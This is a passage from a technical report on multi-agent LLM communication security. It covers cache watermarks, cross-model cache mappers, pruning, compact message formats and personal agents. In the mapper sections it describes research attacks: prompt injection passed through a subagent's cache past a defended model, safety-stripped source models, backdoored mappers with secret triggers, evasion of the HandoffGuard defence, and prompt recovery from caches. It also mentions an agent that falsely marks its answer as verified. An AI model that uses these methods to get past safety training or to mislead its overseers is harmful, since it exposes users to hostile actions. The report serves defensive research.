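The watermark identifies whose key marked a cache. Across 1,500 handoffs between Qwen3-4B agents, the correct key always scored at least 0.291, and a wrong key never scored above 0.007. The agents' accuracy on school mathematics was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without it. Beheshti and Xu can also derive the key partly from the question, which makes it difficult to replay a cache from another question. Only 1 of 500 such replays passed the check, compared with all 500 when the key stayed the same.

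Their evidence that the watermark detects tampering is much weaker. They report 100% detection under every attack, but this means that the checker still found the watermark in the altered caches, so those caches pass under their own rule. One attack cut the team's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the overall score only from 0.307 to 0.302. Compressing the caches by storing the numbers less precisely did no harm, yet it lowered the score further, to 0.296. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a destructive attack from ordinary compression.

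Scores for individual layers were more informative. When Beheshti and Xu altered 17 of the model's 36 layers, the average score fell in all 17 and stayed the same in the other 19. But the drops were small, such as from 0.136 to 0.122 in one layer, and they were found by comparing each altered cache with its original, which a receiver wouldn't have. Beheshti and Xu suggest that a receiver could instead compare the scores with typical values for each layer, but they did not test how reliably this would expose a single altered cache.

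KVMARK is more convincing as a way to detect an agent that ignores its input. Each agent adds to the cache it received, so the planner's watermark should still be in the cache when it reaches the last agent. When the critic replaced the planner's work with its own invention, the planner's watermark appeared to be present in only 3 of 500 cases. If the critic marked the replacement with its own key, that mark identified the critic. A MAC on each agent's part of the cache could in principle reveal the same omission, because later agents leave the earlier parts unchanged.

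| Event | MAC manifest | KVMARK |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the cache in transit | Rejects it | Overall score usually still passes |
| Software compresses the cache after the sender has protected it | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| An agent discards earlier agents' work | Not designed to check this | Detects it in nearly all tests |
| A compromised agent keeps its input and adds hostile content | Accepts it | Accepts it |

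Beheshti and Xu say that KVMARK can't detect the compromised agent in the last row. The watermark is also slow for now. For a cache of only 14 tokens, adding it took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154, and both times grow in proportion to length. At the 1,900 tokens of cache behind a typical HiddenBench question, adding the watermark would take about 30 seconds and checking it about 21, whereas the team exchanging text needed 3 seconds for the whole job. Beheshti and Xu expect better use of the graphics processor to make it much faster.

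## Internal memory translated from one model to another

So far, the agents that shared caches ran on copies of one model, but a developer may want to mix models. In the shop's case, a small, cheap model could read the release notes and a large one could edit the code. The large model can't use the small one's cache directly, so researchers have built mappers, which are learned functions that convert one model's cache into a form another can use. An early design, *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), used a neural network to merge the sender's cache with the receiver's. The receiver still had to process the shared text, a step that newer mappers remove.

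### Why a cache fits only one model

A cache has separate entries for each layer of a model, and Qwen3-32B has 1.6 times as many layers as Qwen3-14B, so their layers don't match one to one. Even when two models store equally long lists of numbers, those numbers mean different things because each model learned its own way of representing text.

A handoff through a mapper has three steps:

1. The source model reads the context and fills its own cache.
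2. The mapper converts this into an estimate of the cache that the target model would have computed.
3. The target model processes the last piece of the input and writes its answer from the converted cache.

In symbols,

$$\hat{C}_T(x) = M(C_S(x))$$

where *x* is the context, *C_S*(*x*) the cache that the source model *S* computes from it, *M* the mapper, and *Ĉ_T*(*x*) the estimate of the target model *T*'s own cache.

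Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, describe NVIDIA's mapper, which does the conversion with simple linear formulas. For attention head *h* in layer *l* of the target, it estimates the keys as

$$\hat K^{l,h} = X^{l} W^{l,h} + b^{l,h}$$

Each row of *X* holds one token's keys from the source layers that best predict target layer *l*. *W* is a table of weights, and *b* is a list of constants. Values have their own weights and constants. The mapper from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B uses eight source layers, so for each head it turns 8,192 numbers per token into 128. Keys also encode a token's position, so the software removes the source model's position code before mapping and adds the target model's afterwards.

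To find the weights, Heo and colleagues ran both models on the same 500 extracts from web pages and calculated

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where *Y* holds the keys that the target computed for the same tokens, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ*, set to 0.01, keeps the solution stable when several source layers carry similar information. (They first shift *X* and *Y* so that each column averages zero.) The calculation minimises numerical error. It gives no special weight to whatever makes the target refuse a harmful request.

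### What a mapper saves

Qwen3-32B took 6,975 milliseconds to read 32,768 tokens, while mapping a cache of that length took 278 milliseconds. Across all the model pairs and lengths that Heo and colleagues timed, mapping was 2.7 to 25 times faster than reading. Averaged over five benchmarks, the target model kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy on four of six pairs, and 42% and 44% on the other two. *Latent-in-the-Middle* traces the worst of these failures to how token positions were handled and reports much better accuracy after correcting this.

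These percentages compare the target only with itself, but a developer could also let the smaller model answer. Qwen3-14B alone beat Qwen3-32B working from a mapped cache on three of the five benchmarks. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.1 on school mathematics, where the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model alone solved 56.1% of the problems and the 70B model working from a mapped cache solved 14.8%. In such cases the handoff takes extra time and makes the answer worse.

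The time saving also depends on the rest of the system. Heo and colleagues did not count the time needed to deliver the mapped cache to the program running the target. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheBridge*, timed the whole process and found that NVIDIA's mapper took 2.8 times as long as rereading 8,000 tokens. Their own mapper, CacheBridge, takes about a sixth as long as rereading at 32,000 tokens, although rereading is still faster below about 2,000. In a simulated retail service, it raised throughput from 3.18 to 6.18 requests per second while the agents completed almost as many tasks (43 of 165, against 44), which could give a busy provider a strong reason to adopt it.

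Each direction between two models needs its own mapper, so five models need up to 20. A2A was meant to eliminate the same kind of growth in custom connections.

### A defended model that never reads the page

*Latent-in-the-Middle* tested what happens to a model's safety training in such a handoff. It used three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3) and four types of mapper: NVIDIA's linear one, a neural-network version of it, CacheBridge, and SwaT from *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), which also works between families. Each mapper was fitted once on web text and once on chat conversations, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 settings. The paper's framework, CHASM, groups attacks by the part of the handoff they exploit.

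The main finding is that a model's safety training can fail when another model reads the input for it. A model decides whether to refuse a request based on its internal representation of that request, and training against prompt injection teaches it to represent trusted instructions and outside data differently. In a handoff, another model builds that representation. The shop's coordinator might have excellent training against hostile web pages, but it receives another model's representation of the page instead of reading the page itself.

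The prompt-injection test used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for outside data. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model without this training, was the subagent that read the content. In 208 samples, using eight variants, the researchers planted a harmless instruction to print a certain word, then counted the answers that began with that word.

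| Model that read the content | How its cache reached Meta-SecAlign-8B | Injections followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B itself | No handoff | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Any of the four default mappers, fitted on web text | 26.2% to 29.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SwaT, fitted on chats | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | The other three mappers, fitted on chats | 1.9% to 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the injection training | Directly, with no mapper | 31.9% |

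The 1.9% is misleading because the model often refused the user's whole request in that setting. On a second benchmark, whose planted tasks included coding requests and harmful questions, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 6.7% and 20.1%.

The last row of the table is the most informative because it involves no mapping error. Meta-SecAlign-8B can use its parent model's cache without conversion, and its general abilities stayed intact. It still followed nearly as many injections as the parent model did on its own (34.7%), so a more accurate mapper would probably not restore the protection. The mappers in this test were fitted for the parent model, but for the same reason the researchers doubt that refitting them for Meta-SecAlign-8B would be enough.

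The experiment compared the handoff only with a main agent that reads everything itself, not with a subagent that sends back a written report, as today's subagents usually do. Llama-3.2-3B followed 42.7% of the injections on its own, so its written reports could be compromised too. The results show how much protection a developer loses by delegating through a cache, but not how much they would keep by delegating in text. They also don't show whether training the subagent to resist injections would solve the problem.

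### More answers to harmful requests

For harmful requests, the researchers mainly used 240 from the HarmBench benchmark. The target models answered 18.8% (Qwen), 30.0% (Llama) and 25.0% (Ministral) of these when they read them directly. With an ordinary source model and no attack, the handoff significantly raised the rate in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. It lowered the rate in four Llama settings, by up to 15.8 points, but only two of these reductions persisted when the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token.

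Attacks on each component had larger effects:

| Component | What the attacker needs | Settings with a significant rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Control of the request's wording | 21 of 24 | 69.2 points |
| Repeated handoffs | A way to make the session switch models | 16 of 24 | 38.8 points |
| Source | Control of the model that reads the request | 24 of 24 | 45.4 points |
| Mapper | Full knowledge of both models and the mapper | 11 of 24 | 55.0 points |

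The rows have different baselines. The input row compares the same wording with and without a handoff, while the mapper row compares two optimised attacks on 40 requests that the models had otherwise refused. In the most extreme case, the attack through the mapper succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 37.5% for the ordinary version run on the target alone.

The source attack is the most consistent. The researchers replaced the source with a public copy that had its safety training removed. One such copy of Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B normally refuses, and Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them through the handoff. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to those with the normal source, so a routine test of ability would not have exposed the swap.

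Someone who deliberately runs an altered model gains less than these numbers suggest, since that model already answers most of the requests and the larger model adds only its greater ability. A developer who unknowingly downloads a tampered model faces a greater risk, because the safety of the whole system depends on a component that nobody meant to trust.

Repeated handoffs reduce ability as well as safety. After six handoffs, every chain of models had lost at least 28 points on school mathematics. Multiple-choice tests can fail to show this loss. With CacheBridge on Qwen, three handoffs cut the mathematics score from about 91% to 8%, while the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test was still 71.2%.

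### HandoffGuard

The researchers propose a correction, HandoffGuard, that the receiving side applies to a mapped cache before the target uses it. For each token and layer, it computes

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + r \, U \, g(D \bar z)$$

where *z* is the token's keys and values joined into one list, and *z̄* is the same list with the keys and the values each scaled to length one. The matrix *D* compresses *z̄* to 64 numbers, *g* is a fixed nonlinear function, *U* expands the result to full size, and *r* restores the token's original scale. The design borrows from LCGuard, but LCGuard changes a cache at the sender to hide private details.

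During training, the target first answers each request by reading it normally. *U* and *D* are then adjusted until the target, working from the corrected cache, assigns nearly the same probabilities to the first 32 tokens of that answer as it did when reading the request. The examples include harmful and harmless requests, and caches from normal and altered source models. Since the goal is to reproduce the target's usual behaviour, harmless requests should still get useful answers.

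These are the shares of HarmBench requests answered when the source's safety training had been removed:

| Target model | Reading for itself | Handoff without guard | Handoff with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% |

All three rates are at most 4.5 points above the native rate, and the guard lowered scores on the general-knowledge test by at most 1.8 points. A stricter version brought all three rates below the native rate but refused 87.4% of harmless role-play requests on Llama. These tests used the same altered models as the training, so they don't show how well the guard would work on one it wasn't trained on.

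The guard failed against an attacker who knew its weights and retrained the source model to get past it. Even with the stricter version, the targets then answered 73.3% to 87.5% of the harmful requests. When the researchers retrained the source without using the guard, the rates stayed below the native rates on the two pairs they tested. An operator therefore has to keep the guard's weights secret, and the researchers say the guard doesn't replace authenticating the source. A MAC could reveal that an outsider had substituted another model's cache, but a cache from a tampered model that the developer had installed would still pass the check.

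HandoffGuard helps against prompt injection mainly by making the target refuse. With it, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 10.0% of injections instead of 29.6%, and refused 24.2% of inputs containing an injection instead of 7.4%. For the shop, a coordinator that refuses to repair the date code is better than one that installs a hostile package, but anyone who can edit the release notes could then stop the work.

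On long inputs, the guard takes 3.6% to 8.2% as long as the target's own reading. NVIDIA's mapper took about 4% of the reading time in the 32,768-token example, a 25-fold speedup. If the guard took the same share there, adding it would reduce the speedup to between 8 and 13 times, which is still a large saving.

### Readable caches and tampered mappers

A mapped cache still exposes the text behind it. *Latent-in-the-Middle* reports in an appendix that an observer who has the mapped cache and knows which public model will receive it can recover most of the prompt. With NVIDIA's mapper on Qwen, the paper's attack recovered 94.6% of the tokens in 500 invented private records, including all ten private fields in each record. A better mapper won't fix this, because the cache has to preserve information about the prompt's words for the receiving model to use it. Operators should therefore encrypt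 a mapped cache as carefully as the original documents, both in transit and in storage.

Sending only part of a cache may not keep the rest private either. In *KV-Repurpose* (2026), models occasionally reproduced a name that appeared in the text before the cached segment but not in the segment itself. Later tokens can carry traces of earlier ones, so cutting a customer's address out of the cache might leave some of it behind.

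An attacker can also tamper with the mapper. The researchers made tampered mappers that weakened the target's refusals only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. On Qwen, the trigger raised the share of harmful requests answered from 20.8% with a clean mapper to between 38.3% and 49.2%. Without the trigger, the tampered mapper looked safer than the clean one, so a company choosing between them on a normal safety test would have picked the tampered one. A company can avoid downloading a tampered mapper by fitting its own, which took Heo and colleagues only 47 to 87 minutes per pair on a server with eight graphics processors. It would still have to trust the data it fits the mapper on, since an attacker could tamper with that instead.

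### Which products transfer caches between models

Very few products seem to translate memory between models yet. In September 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that existing serving systems reuse caches only within one model. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes a need to share a cache among graphics processors when a model is too large for one of them. This sharing requires no mapper because the cache stays within one model. Coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI delegate work in text.

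*Latent-in-the-Middle* identifies one commercial example, OneTriangle, which described a hosted mapping service in November 2026. The service fits mappers on customers' data and lets customers download the weights, so a tampered mapper is a practical concern for such a service. A large provider could also map caches between its own models without telling anyone. However, the published attacks were carried out in a laboratory on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and there is no evidence that anyone has attacked a working product this way.

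*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) extends the technique to model designs that NVIDIA's study left out. It trains the translator on chats so that the target model makes the same predictions from a translated cache as from its own. HandoffGuard has a similar goal, but its training also includes altered source models. *BridgeKV* (2026) has a large model read the input and a small one write the answer. This split might help against injections if the large model is better defended, but nobody has tested it. For harmful requests, *Latent-in-the-Middle* found that handing off to a smaller model was about as risky as handing off to a larger one.

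### What it would cost to reread the text

The simplest remedy is for the coordinator to discard the mapped cache and read the untrusted page itself. This should restore the protection its training provides. With that protection, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 0.4% of injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in the other. If the coordinator also kept the mapped cache, the cache could still carry the hostile instruction.

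The delay is short for one page. Qwen3-32B took about 0.4 seconds to read 8,000 tokens in Qu and colleagues' system and about 1.2 seconds in Heo and colleagues' tests, and the shop's release notes are half that length. A developer waiting for a bug fix would hardly notice. The larger problem is that the page now fills the coordinator's working memory. A short written report would avoid this, though the subagent might still repeat a hostile instruction in that report.

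A busy service loses more by rereading everything at each change of model, because it gives up the whole saving, which in the retail simulation meant roughly half its peak throughput. It could reread less by cutting the cache just before the first untrusted page and processing everything after that point as text. The earlier part of the cache can't contain the hostile instruction, because a model computes each token's keys and values only from that token and the ones before it. The saving would then depend on how late in the session the untrusted text appears. Nobody has yet tested whether a model's training against injection still works when it reads the page as text but receives the user's instructions through a mapper.

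## Fewer and shorter messages

Developers can also cut costs while keeping some or all messages as text, either by removing links between agents, which researchers call pruning, or by making each message more compact. Pruning changes how far an attack can spread, and compact formats change what software and people can check.

### Deleting links that seem to add little

Much of the work on pruning goes back to AgentPrune, a method introduced in *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly deleted 10% to 30% of the links between agents in teams of four. This raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 2.83%, so some of the messages had not been helping.

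AgentPrune chooses links more carefully by giving each one a weight, running the team for a few rounds, and adjusting the weights to favour accurate answers and a simple pattern of links. It then deletes the weakest links and uses the remaining network for the rest of the job. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut input tokens by 28.1% to 72.8% in two existing frameworks. Their token counts give a range of 12% to 75%, because two of the percentages don't match the counts beside them. On a school mathematics test, the cost of running one framework fell from $234.76 to $57.17 with no loss of accuracy.

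Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GoAgent*, build a network from scratch instead of trimming a dense one. A language model first writes a menu of about 16 groups, each with fixed roles and internal links. One group has an analyst who sets out the problem, a programmer who writes code for it and an inspector who checks the code. Given a task, a small trained program picks one group after another until it picks a stop symbol. Each time it adds a group, it also decides which earlier groups should send their results to the new one. The probability that it produces network *G* for task *Q* is

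$$P(G \mid Q) = \prod_{i} P(M_i \mid G_{<i}, Q) \prod_{j<i} P(e_{ji} \mid M_i, G_{<i}, Q)$$

where *M_i* is the *i*-th group, *G_{<i}* the network built so far, and *e_ji* the presence or absence of a link from group *j* to group *i*. To train the program, Chen and colleagues ran many different networks on practice questions, kept those that gave the right answer, and favoured the ones with the fewest groups and links.

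GoAgent used 17% fewer tokens than the strongest earlier method. It averaged 93.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 92.6% for ARG-Designer, which adds agents one at a time, and 82.2% for a network in which every agent is linked to every other.

Chen and colleagues then put hostile text into one agent's instructions, and GoAgent still scored 89.54%. That corresponds to 137 of the 153 MMLU questions in their test, down from 140 without an attack. They describe sharp drops for ARG-Designer and for G-Designer, another method that links agents individually. In a similar attack by Zhang and colleagues, a complete network's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.4%. After pruning, the same network's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 83.9%.

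These results make pruning look like a defence, but the explanation for GoAgent's resilience is doubtful. Chen and colleagues credit a filter that removes signals unrelated to the task. The filter works while the program is choosing the network, using descriptions of the task and the groups. It doesn't read the messages that agents later send, so it can't remove a hostile one. The researchers tested GoAgent without the filter only on ordinary questions.

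The size of the network is a more likely explanation. GoAgent typically selects fewer than three groups, and a single model call can play all the roles within a group. The analyst then sends no message to the inspector that an on-path attacker could intercept. But the inspector is now the same model reading the same input as the analyst, so its opinion is much less independent.

Training also gives GoAgent no reason to keep a link that only improves security. It may cut off an inspector agent that never changes an answer on the practice questions, even if that agent would have caught an attack. AgentPrune has a related weakness, because an agent that turns hostile after the pruning keeps its remaining links.

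### Does a sparser network give an attacker fewer routes?

Six agents have 15 two-way links in a complete network, but only 5 in a star, where five agents talk only to a central one. A hostile agent at the edge of the star can still influence all the others through the centre. Pruning links makes some routes between agents longer, but every agent can still reach every other unless the pruning splits the team into separate parts.

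*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compared these two layouts with one hostile agent among the six. After ten rounds, the attack had succeeded in 33% of cases in the complete network. In the star, it succeeded in 24% of cases from the edge and 65% from the centre. If the attacker took over one of the star's agents at random, the expected rate would be

$$\frac{0.65 + 5 \times 0.24}{6} \approx 0.31$$

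which is almost the same as in the complete network. Removing two-thirds of the links therefore hardly helped against an attacker who can't choose a target, and it doubled the success of one who can. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also found that targeting the best-connected agents is the cheapest way to overturn a convention that a group has settled on.

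Pruning can also remove second opinions. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, teams arranged as a chain lost up to 20.8% of their performance under attack, much more than the complete network. The same thing happened when attackers tried to plant wrong answers in AutoGen's messages. But in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the weakest layout depended on the model. The star, the chain and a third layout were each weakest with a different one.

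The case for fewer links is stronger when the aim is to keep data private. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private data leaks between agents, recommends sparse or hierarchical links. But it also recommends limiting the number of links each agent has and the privileges of central agents.

The shop's subagents are all already connected to the coordinator. Cutting the links among them would keep customer data in fewer places, but it wouldn't make the coordinator any easier to correct. The developer could use some of the saved tokens to run a separate checker that reads the release notes itself and reports to the developer, a link that pruning would probably delete.

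### Agreeing on a format

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, a system in which agents use free text for rare requests and agree on a fixed format for frequent ones. In one demonstration, a tour company's agent asks a weather agent for forecasts. At first, both agents use a language model to write and read full sentences. When this becomes expensive, they negotiate a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of the format. A request now contains a place and a date, and a reply contains the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each agent's model then writes a short program, called a routine, to handle its side, and the two routines can exchange forecasts without calling a model.

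Negotiating the format and writing the routines cost 4.3 cents, while a free-text exchange cost about 2 cents, so the format was cheaper overall by the third forecast. In a larger demonstration with 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in free text. The comparison doesn't include how often the requests succeeded. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a later account of Agora, notes that agents can still use free text for new or one-off tasks.

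This saving can improve security. A routine written to read a temperature will not carry out an instruction hidden in the reply, because no model reads the reply. But a model does read the protocol document, so an instruction hidden there could affect the code the model writes, which may run thousands of times.

Agora identifies each document by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. A message carries the hash and a list of places to download the document, and the receiver checks that what it downloads matches. Nobody can then quietly change the meaning of an agreed format. Several other things still need checking:

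- **Whether the document is acceptable.** A hostile document has a valid hash too. Agora's agents can reuse documents written by agents they have never dealt with, so a bad one could spread. Marro and colleagues count the absence of human supervision as an advantage, which means that nobody approves a document unless the operator adds that step.
- **Whether it contains instructions for the model.** An attacker could write a document that leads the model to produce a harmful routine. The operator should run routines without access to files or passwords they don't need.
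- **Whether both routines follow it.** The hash covers the document but not the code. If the weather agent's routine returned Fahrenheit by mistake, an 11-degree day would arrive as 52, which is a valid number. A few shared test cases would reveal this.
- **What happens after an error.** When a routine fails, Agora's agents can return to free text, which brings back the risk of prompt injection. An attacker might cause errors for that purpose. For an order to install software, the receiver should refuse the message instead.

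### One request in three forms

A developer can also use a typed record, a message divided into named fields, and still have a model read it. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol with six formats, from free text to internal memory, and tests the first two. Typed records averaged 765 tokens per task, against 1,215 for free text. Wrapping the same prose in the kind of structured envelope that A2A uses saved only 7%.

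Another model rated the results 5.70 out of 10 with typed records and 5.54 with free text. Prakash tested only 20 tasks per format and the scores varied widely, so typed records could still be about two points worse than free text. The paper's claim that LDP detects 96% of attacks and A2A only 6% comes from comparing features of the two designs, not from attacking working systems.

Suppose the shop's coordinator sends the agent that handles releases this 60-word request:

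> Install the delivery-date fix, build 418, on the shop's test site at 22:00 UTC on 3 June. Run the checkout tests afterwards. If any test fails, restore build 417 and send me the error log. Do not change the live shop or any customer records. The developer approved this for the test site only, and the approval expires at midnight.

As a typed record, it might look like this:

```
action: install
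build: 418
site: test
start: 2026-06-03T22:00Z
tests: checkout
restore_if_failed: 417
send_log: yes
off_limits: live_shop, customer_records
approved_by: developer
approval_ends: 2026-06-04T00:00Z
```

If the two agents often exchange such orders, they could agree on a document called R7 that specifies everything except the builds, the site and the times. The request then shrinks to one line:

```
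R7 418 T 2606032200 417 2606040000
```

The three versions have about 330, 210 and 34 characters. They also allow different automatic checks:

| Question | Prose | Typed record | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything missing? | A model has to judge | Code compares it with a list of required fields | Code counts the entries |
| Does the build exist, and may this sender use that site? | Code can check after a model has extracted the details | Code looks them up | Code looks them up using R7 |
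| Does it contain a hostile instruction? | A filter may catch familiar wording | Code rejects values that are not on the permitted list | Code does the same, but somebody must also inspect R7 |
| Has anyone changed it on the way? | A MAC or signature reveals it | A MAC or signature reveals it | A MAC or signature reveals it, if it also covers R7's hash |

The typed record also makes the coordinator specify a time zone, whereas "midnight" in the prose could mean midnight in London or in UTC. But the record leaves out the words "delivery-date fix", which might help a person reading the prose notice if build 418 is actually some other change.

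The prose also repeats information, which makes some errors easier to spot. It mentions the test site twice and puts the live shop off limits, so a request to install the build on the live shop would contradict the rest of the message. Code could find the same contradiction in the typed record. In the shorthand, a single wrong letter might send the build to the live shop, and nothing else in the message would contradict it. A MAC can't detect this error if the coordinator's own model made it, so the release agent should also check the site against a separate list of permissions.

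### Symbols and hidden vectors

People design most typed records, or can at least read them. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026), models invent their own shorthand. Each "language" has a card listing its symbols, grammar and rules. The models write many cards, try them on practice questions, and use the answers that were both correct and short to write the next generation of cards. After five generations, a model chooses one or more of the languages for each new question.

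With these languages, Qwen3-32B solved 89.4% of a set of mathematics problems using 206 tokens per problem. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it solved 89.3% using 845 tokens per problem. On harder competition problems, the languages cut its token use by more than half, and its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 45.2%. Pei and colleagues describe the overall saving as three- to sixfold, but in their main results it ranges from 1.6 to 5 times. These figures exclude the tokens in the cards, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long. Including them at the lower price for cached text reduces the saving only slightly.

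In most of the experiments, one model reasons in symbols that it also reads itself, so the results are indirect evidence about messages between different agents. When Qwen3-8B used languages invented by the smaller Qwen3-4B, its score on the same mathematics problems dropped from 86.8% to 81.8%. Larger models performed well with languages from Qwen3-8B. A company that replaces one of its agents with another model would therefore have to check that the new model interprets the symbols correctly.

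An auditor can read the symbols and look them up on the card, but a whole argument written in them is harder to follow than one in prose. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having a smaller model write an explanation for people.

HyLaT, from Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, sends part of each message as text and part as latent communication. Each agent puts its reasoning into six hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers from inside the model, and then writes its answer in words. This is far less data than a full KV cache. The agents need training to produce and understand such messages. In the main test, three copies of a small Llama model debated each question for two rounds:

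| Messages | Tokens per question | Time | Average accuracy | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, without extra training | 1,247 | 13.2 s | 49.5% | Reasons and answers |
| Text, with training | 505 | 5.5 s | 58.4% | Reasons and answers |
| HyLaT | 72 | 1.5 s | 57.8% | Answers |
| Hidden vectors until the last round | 57 | 0.7 s | 56.2% | Final answers |

Almost two-thirds of the saving between the first row and HyLaT came from training the agents to write shorter text, which left the reasons readable. A developer who needs an audit record could make only that change and still have a system that runs more than twice as fast as before. Mou and colleagues tested only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so larger models might gain more or less from the hidden part.

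### A readable message can leave things out

A message is readable if an auditor can understand it, and faithful if it states everything the receiver will act on, in the sense the receiver will understand it. The shop's one-line shorthand is hard to read, but it can be faithful if the auditor has R7 and the release agent's routine follows it. A HyLaT message contains a clear answer but may not be faithful, because the next agent also receives six vectors that nobody can read.

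Those vectors seem to influence the agents. In the second round, HyLaT's agents paid most attention to each other's hidden vectors when producing their own, and to a mixture of text and vectors when writing their answers, although Mou and colleagues caution that attention doesn't prove influence. Moderate random noise in the vectors left the majority's accuracy stable, which suggests that the written answers contain much of the information the team needs. But random noise is a weak test of security, because an attacker would choose the changes deliberately.

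Text can be unfaithful too. Prakash gives an example in which an agent has to judge whether a customer's review is positive. The typed version cuts the last three words of the review, although Prakash says it keeps all the relevant information. The cut doesn't change the verdict on this satisfied customer's review, but a similar cut could remove "on the test site only" from a request. In another of the paper's experiments, a model combined reports from three agents, one of which falsely labeled its answer as verified and 99% certain. The average rating fell to 6.85, from 7.85 without any labels. The experiment had only 15 tasks, too few to rule out chance, but a developer should still treat a field such as "verified" as a claim until software has checked it.

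Pei and colleagues propose having a smaller model write a readable explanation of the symbols, but that explanation might be wrong, and the receiving agent would act on the original symbols. For fixed shorthand, ordinary code can use the agreed document to expand each message into a full sentence, with the same result every time and no model tokens. The operator should store the expanded sentence with the original message and the version of the document used, since a later version might give the same message a different meaning.

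For actions that could do harm, the operator can have the software take the details of the action only from the visible message. The release agent's software would read the build, the site and the time from the logged record and ignore anything the model inferred from hidden vectors or surrounding text. The vectors could still influence the agent's other decisions, such as how it interprets a failed test. To measure that influence, the operator could occasionally rerun the agent with only the visible part of a message and check whether its decision changes.

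## Personal agents that exchange private information

The shop's agents all work for one developer, but a personal agent may have to answer an agent that works for somebody else. It often has access to its user's email, calendar and accounts. It saves the most time when it has broad access and rarely has to check with its user. Both conditions also make it easier for private information to reach the wrong recipient.

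### Which personal agents talk to each other

Instinct, from a startup in San Francisco, takes instructions by text or phone call. OKDiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp* describes an invitation-only service that can read a user's Gmail and calendar, draft replies, make bookings and use stored passwords. One person can also add it to a group chat, according to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*

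The public evidence that Instinct agents write to each other is mainly users' own posts. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) quotes two from September. Aaron Via described having one Instinct ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and joked about never having to talk to the family again, which implies that it worked. Luba Yudasina told her Instinct to contact her boyfriend's and plan a surprise, then posted what his Instinct had texted him. Neither post explains what permission the sister or the boyfriend had given.

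Meta's Muse is more closed. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own cloud computer, which no one else's agent can reach. A separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users choose how much access Muse gets to each app, and it is supposed to check with them before it sends an email or buys something. In October, Meta previewed a protocol that would connect Muse to businesses' agents. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) distinguishes this from connecting one person's Muse to another's.

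OpenAI's Dots can't talk directly to each other either. Samir Ahmed, who leads the technical work on them, said on 1 December that OpenAI wanted them to be able to but wasn't actively working on it, Exame reports. A Dot can do research unprompted, but then it can only read permitted information and write private notes. When OpenAI added text messaging in October, each Dot could text only its owner, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026).

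These limits cover direct connections. Muse can send email, so it could write to someone whose own agent reads the inbox and drafts the reply. The two agents would then be exchanging messages even though neither company had built a way for them to.

People have also brought agents together deliberately. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a dinner for 22 founders and investors in New York, where 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The agents were under a rule to share only what their humans had permitted. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents for 69 employees negotiated second-hand sales and closed 186 deals.

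### Why a secure channel can carry a wrong disclosure

Suppose the sister's agent confirms that the request came from Via's agent and sends the code over an encrypted connection. Authentication and encryption have both worked, but the sister may not have wanted to share the code. That would be a failure of authorization, and it is hard to detect because her agent is allowed both to read the code and to send messages to Via.

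Researchers often judge such cases by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow in ways that suit its context. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists five things that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. Sharing a postal address is appropriate when arranging a delivery but not when asking for product support. An agent allowed to read the address for one purpose is not automatically allowed to share it for another.

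The surprise is a harder case because an agent should normally tell its user what other people's agents have asked for, and here that would spoil the plan. Encryption keeps the plan from strangers, but the agent that receives the message has to keep it from its own user.

Some of the people affected have no agent. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* describes internal instructions, extracted by a security researcher, for creating a page on every person in a user's life. Meta says other users and agents can't access this information. If personal agents start answering each other, Meta will need a more detailed rule about access, and the people on those pages will have no settings of their own to change.

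### One permission, many buyers

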